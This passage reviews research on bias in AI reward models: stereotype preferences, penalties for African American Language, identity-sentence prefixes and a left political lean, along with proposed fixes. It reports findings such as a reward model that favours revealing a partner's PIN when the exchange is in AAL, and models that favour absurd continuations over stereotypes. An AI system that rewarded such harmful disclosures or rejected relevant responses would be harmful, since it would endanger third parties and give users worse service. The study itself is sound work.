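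Describing someone's values seems to work better. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) built user profiles from World Values Survey answers and style preferences, such as for warm or concise replies. They tested two reward models and four general language models acting as judges. With a full profile, including about 200 statements about values, the best model's accuracy at picking the response that suited the user rose from 42% to about 75%.

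With only the relevant statements, accuracy exceeded 99%, partly because the researchers kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly with those statements. The answers counted as correct also follow from the profiles, so they aren't choices by real users. Without a profile, the models leaned towards secular values and long, confident responses.

### Stereotypes that cancel out

StereoSet, a test first built for language models, gives a sentence about a person and three possible continuations. After "My professor is a Hispanic man", the options are that he came here illegally (the stereotype), that he is a legal citizen (the anti-stereotype) and that the knee was bruised (irrelevant). Another test, BBQ, asks questions such as which of two people committed a crime. Sometimes the text doesn't contain enough information to answer, so the correct choice is that nobody can tell.

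Elle found no common pattern across the seven models. UltraRM, the largest, did well on BBQ but preferred the stereotype on StereoSet for every group tested. Several others chose about equally among the three StereoSet options. A model that can't distinguish sensible continuations from absurd ones is probably too weak for the test to measure stereotyping well.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez ran StereoSet on 27 models, 16 of them dedicated reward models. The table shows how often Skywork's Llama model preferred the stereotype to the anti-stereotype, as percentages converted from the paper's log-odds.

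| Subject of the stereotype | Pairs | Preferred the stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | 64% |
| Profession | 827 | 58% |
| Race | 976 | 43% |
| Religion | 78 | 40% |
| All pairs | 2,123 | 51% |

The total of 51% looks neutral only because opposing preferences cancel out, which hides a clear preference for gender stereotypes. Twelve of the 16 reward models significantly preferred gender stereotypes and 12 preferred occupational ones, while none significantly preferred the opposite. On race, seven preferred the stereotype and seven the anti-stereotype. The results for religion are less certain because there are so few pairs.

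Ghazaryan and Dönmez suggest that current preference data reduce racial and religious stereotypes but not those about gender and work. That would make sense if raters and safety guidelines focus more on racial insults than on stereotypical remarks about nurses. But a language model may also assign a higher probability to the stereotypical sentence, and a reward model could inherit that preference even if no rater expressed it.

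WinoGender, a second test of gender bias, changes only the pronoun in a sentence about someone at work. ArmoRM showed almost no preference between "he" and "she" on this test, yet it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on StereoSet (67%) of the five models studied in detail. Both results can be right because a model can favor stereotypes about women without generally preferring one pronoun, and only StereoSet tests for such stereotypes.

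### Avoiding a stereotype by changing the subject

A reward model could score well on stereotype tests by avoiding anything that resembles a stereotype, even when the alternative makes no sense. Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested for this by pairing each stereotype with an irrelevant sentence. Four of the five models they studied in detail chose the stereotype 87% to 95% of the time, as a model that follows the context should. InternLM2-7B, which avoided stereotypes most, chose the irrelevant sentence in 56% of pairs. OffsetBias-8B, trained on data designed to remove biases, did so in 69%.

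If a developer used such a model to select the best of several responses, it might reject relevant ones. But the finding depends on the prompt's format. When the prompt explicitly asked for one more sentence, InternLM2-7B chose the irrelevant sentence only about 13% of the time. It also preferred stereotypes in 55% of pairs, up from 41%, so it no longer avoided them overall. Its original scores may therefore reflect how it handles a prompt with no instruction more than how it treats stereotypes.

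A high rank on the RewardBench leaderboard does not reliably predict any of these results. Across 24 models, the benchmark score correlated strongly with accuracy on tests of safety, morality and ethics (0.80) and moderately with avoiding stereotypes about race (0.56) and religion (0.52). Its correlation with avoiding gender stereotypes was −0.37 and not statistically significant.

Even the link with race and religion mostly reflects differences between families of base models, since it disappeared among models from the same family. The base model may matter more than what the benchmark measures, although models in a family can also share training data and developers.

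### Dialect

Dialect is a clue to who wrote a text, so a reward model that penalises a dialect may be using it as a proxy for the writer's demographics. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language (AAL), a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They used rules to translate 1,843 RewardBench examples from mainstream English into AAL.

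The 17 models chose the better response less often in African American Language (AAL), by four percentage points on average, and the drop was significant for 12 of them. All 17 also scored the mainstream version of a response higher than its AAL translation, even when the prompt was in AAL. A chatbot trained on these scores would therefore learn to answer AAL speakers in mainstream English.

Reward models might penalise the AAL translations partly because they sound odd. Linguistics students who speak AAL rated one set of translation rules only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. Mire and colleagues also tested 2,365 pairs that people had written or translated, mostly tweets. On these, nine models preferred AAL, six preferred mainstream English and two showed no significant preference. But the tweets had no prompt and don't look much like chatbot responses. Neither dataset is a fair test by itself,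 and pairs of ordinary chatbot responses written by AAL speakers would be better than both.

In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) found that reward models scored isolated words found only in AAL higher than words found only in standard English, but often penalised the dialect in full reasoning problems, by amounts that depended on the task and the model. A preference measured on single words, as in the token searches that found low scores for names of minority groups, can therefore reverse in a longer text.

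Elle also found that a simple probe could distinguish the two dialects with at least 99% accuracy from the internal activations of nine instruction-tuned language models. Models can therefore distinguish the dialects before reward-model training starts, though the penalty may come from elsewhere.

### Stated identity

*Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (Kumar, He and colleagues, 2025) used a blunter cue, adding a sentence such as "I am a woman" to the start of a response. It compared this version with the same response with no added sentence or with a different added sentence.

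One reward model, built on Llama 2, was trained on upvotes from a Reddit legal advice forum. It preferred a response with "I am a woman" placed before it to the same response without the phrase 98.8% of the time, and to the "I am a man" version 90% of the time. It preferred "I am black" to "I am white" 79% of the time. Putting "I am a woman" before the worse of two different responses lowered the model's accuracy by 18 percentage points.

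Every identity sentence beat no sentence by at least 90% to 10%, so the result doesn't establish that the forum's users favour women. Much of the effect may be a liking for comments that open with something personal, and a comparison with "I am a lawyer" would help test this. Reward models trained on Anthropic's data, where chatbots wrote the responses, scored responses higher with no sentence than with either "I am a woman" or "I am a man".

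Kumar and colleagues also looked for the source of the bias. Before preference training, the language models had different preferences among the identity sentences. After training on the same Reddit data, their preferences became similar, which suggests that the bias came from the data. The evidence isn't perfect, because the researchers had to measure the models differently before preference training, by asking them which response was better.

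This seems to conflict with Christian and colleagues' finding that differences between base models survived training on identical pairs. But Reddit users vote on thousands of comments with and without an opening personal statement, so training on their votes was far more likely to override the base models' leanings.

### Political leaning

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) reported in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* that three open reward models gave higher average scores to left-leaning statements than to right-leaning ones. They used GPT-3.5 to write 13,855 pairs of statements matched by topic. The left lean was strong on climate change, but on taxation right-leaning statements scored higher.

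Left-leaning raters passing on their politics may not be the only reason reward models lean left. The researchers trained new reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones, using datasets of science questions, facts from Wikipedia, common misconceptions and everyday knowledge. They removed the few examples with political content, which made up about 2% of one dataset and under 1% of the others. The resulting models still leaned left in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and model size.

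No rater expressed a political preference in these data, so a reward model can lean left without learning to from left-leaning raters. Fulay and colleagues checked whether true statements were worded like left-leaning ones, but similar wording seemed to explain the result for only one dataset. The base models may have learned from their pretraining text which political claims tend to accompany factual writing. GPT-3.5 may also have written better arguments for one side.

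Newer work supports more than one source for the left-leaning bias. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports that pretraining data contains 1.7 to 2.7 times as much politically aligned content as post-training data. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) compares one language model before and after preference training and concludes that the training left its partisan structure intact. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) attributes the bias to the goals of training, arguing that principles such as avoiding harm correlate strongly with left-leaning ones. If so, raters of any political persuasion could produce the bias by following their instructions.

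### What a match can show

These tests can show that a reward model's scores favour some opinions, groups or dialects over others on a particular set of texts. When the texts differ in only one respect, the tests can also show that this difference caused the change in score. They are quick to run on a finished model and don't require the training data.

A match with a group's survey answers is weak evidence of where a reward model's scores came from. Suppose the model's answers resemble those of low-income Southerners. The raters may have included few low-income Southerners, and the model may have no feature that represents them. The opinions may have come from the base model, or the reward model may have favored an answer because its tone or length resembled that of the responses raters chose. To show that the model learned from a group, researchers would still need to train separate reward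 models on each group's choices.

Survey opinions also differ from preferences about chatbot responses. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), 7,434 Americans gave their positions on political issues and rated chatbot responses about them. On each of the 20 issues, at least one response had an approval score above 0.60 from both sides, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who opposes gun control may still approve of a response that explains both positions fairly, so a reward model that learned this person's choices perfectly might not reproduce their survey answers.

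### Harm without a known cause

Some of these differences can reasonably be treated as harmful before anyone knows their source. In one of Mire and colleagues' examples, a user asks for their partner's phone PIN. A reward model preferred the refusal when the exchange was in mainstream English, but preferred the response that revealed the PIN when the exchange was in AAL. The risk to the partner is the same whether the failure came from the raters, the base model or a shortage of AAL in the preference data.

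Mire and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm. The first is worse service for people when a model scores responses in their dialect less accurately, and some AAL speakers describe the extra work of switching to mainstream English to get better results. The second is representational, because consistently scoring a dialect lower portrays it, and by extension its speakers, as deficient. Reward models can also spread such preferences widely. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) found that race and gender predicted the scores of reward models for images, and that optimising images with these models changed the demographic mix of the people shown.

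The argument is weaker for opinions. No single set of scores can match every group's answers, and on a factual question, closely matching a mistaken group would be a fault. It is also unclear what fair treatment of a dialect requires. Mire and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Finch and colleagues in which AAL speakers found a chatbot that used AAL less trustworthy than one that used standard English. Steering replies towards mainstream English may therefore suit some of the AAL speakers it seems to exclude, but lower accuracy in their dialect does not benefit them.

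The source still matters for the repair. Kumar and colleagues added randomly chosen identity sentences to both responses in their training pairs, so that the sentences no longer predicted which response won. This greatly reduced the sentences' effect on accuracy, with little loss in overall performance. Training with sentences about gender also reduced the effect of sentences about race, so the method partly worked for sentences that weren't in the training data. A developer could try the same with dialect by translating randomly chosen responses, but would need translations that AAL speakers accept as natural.
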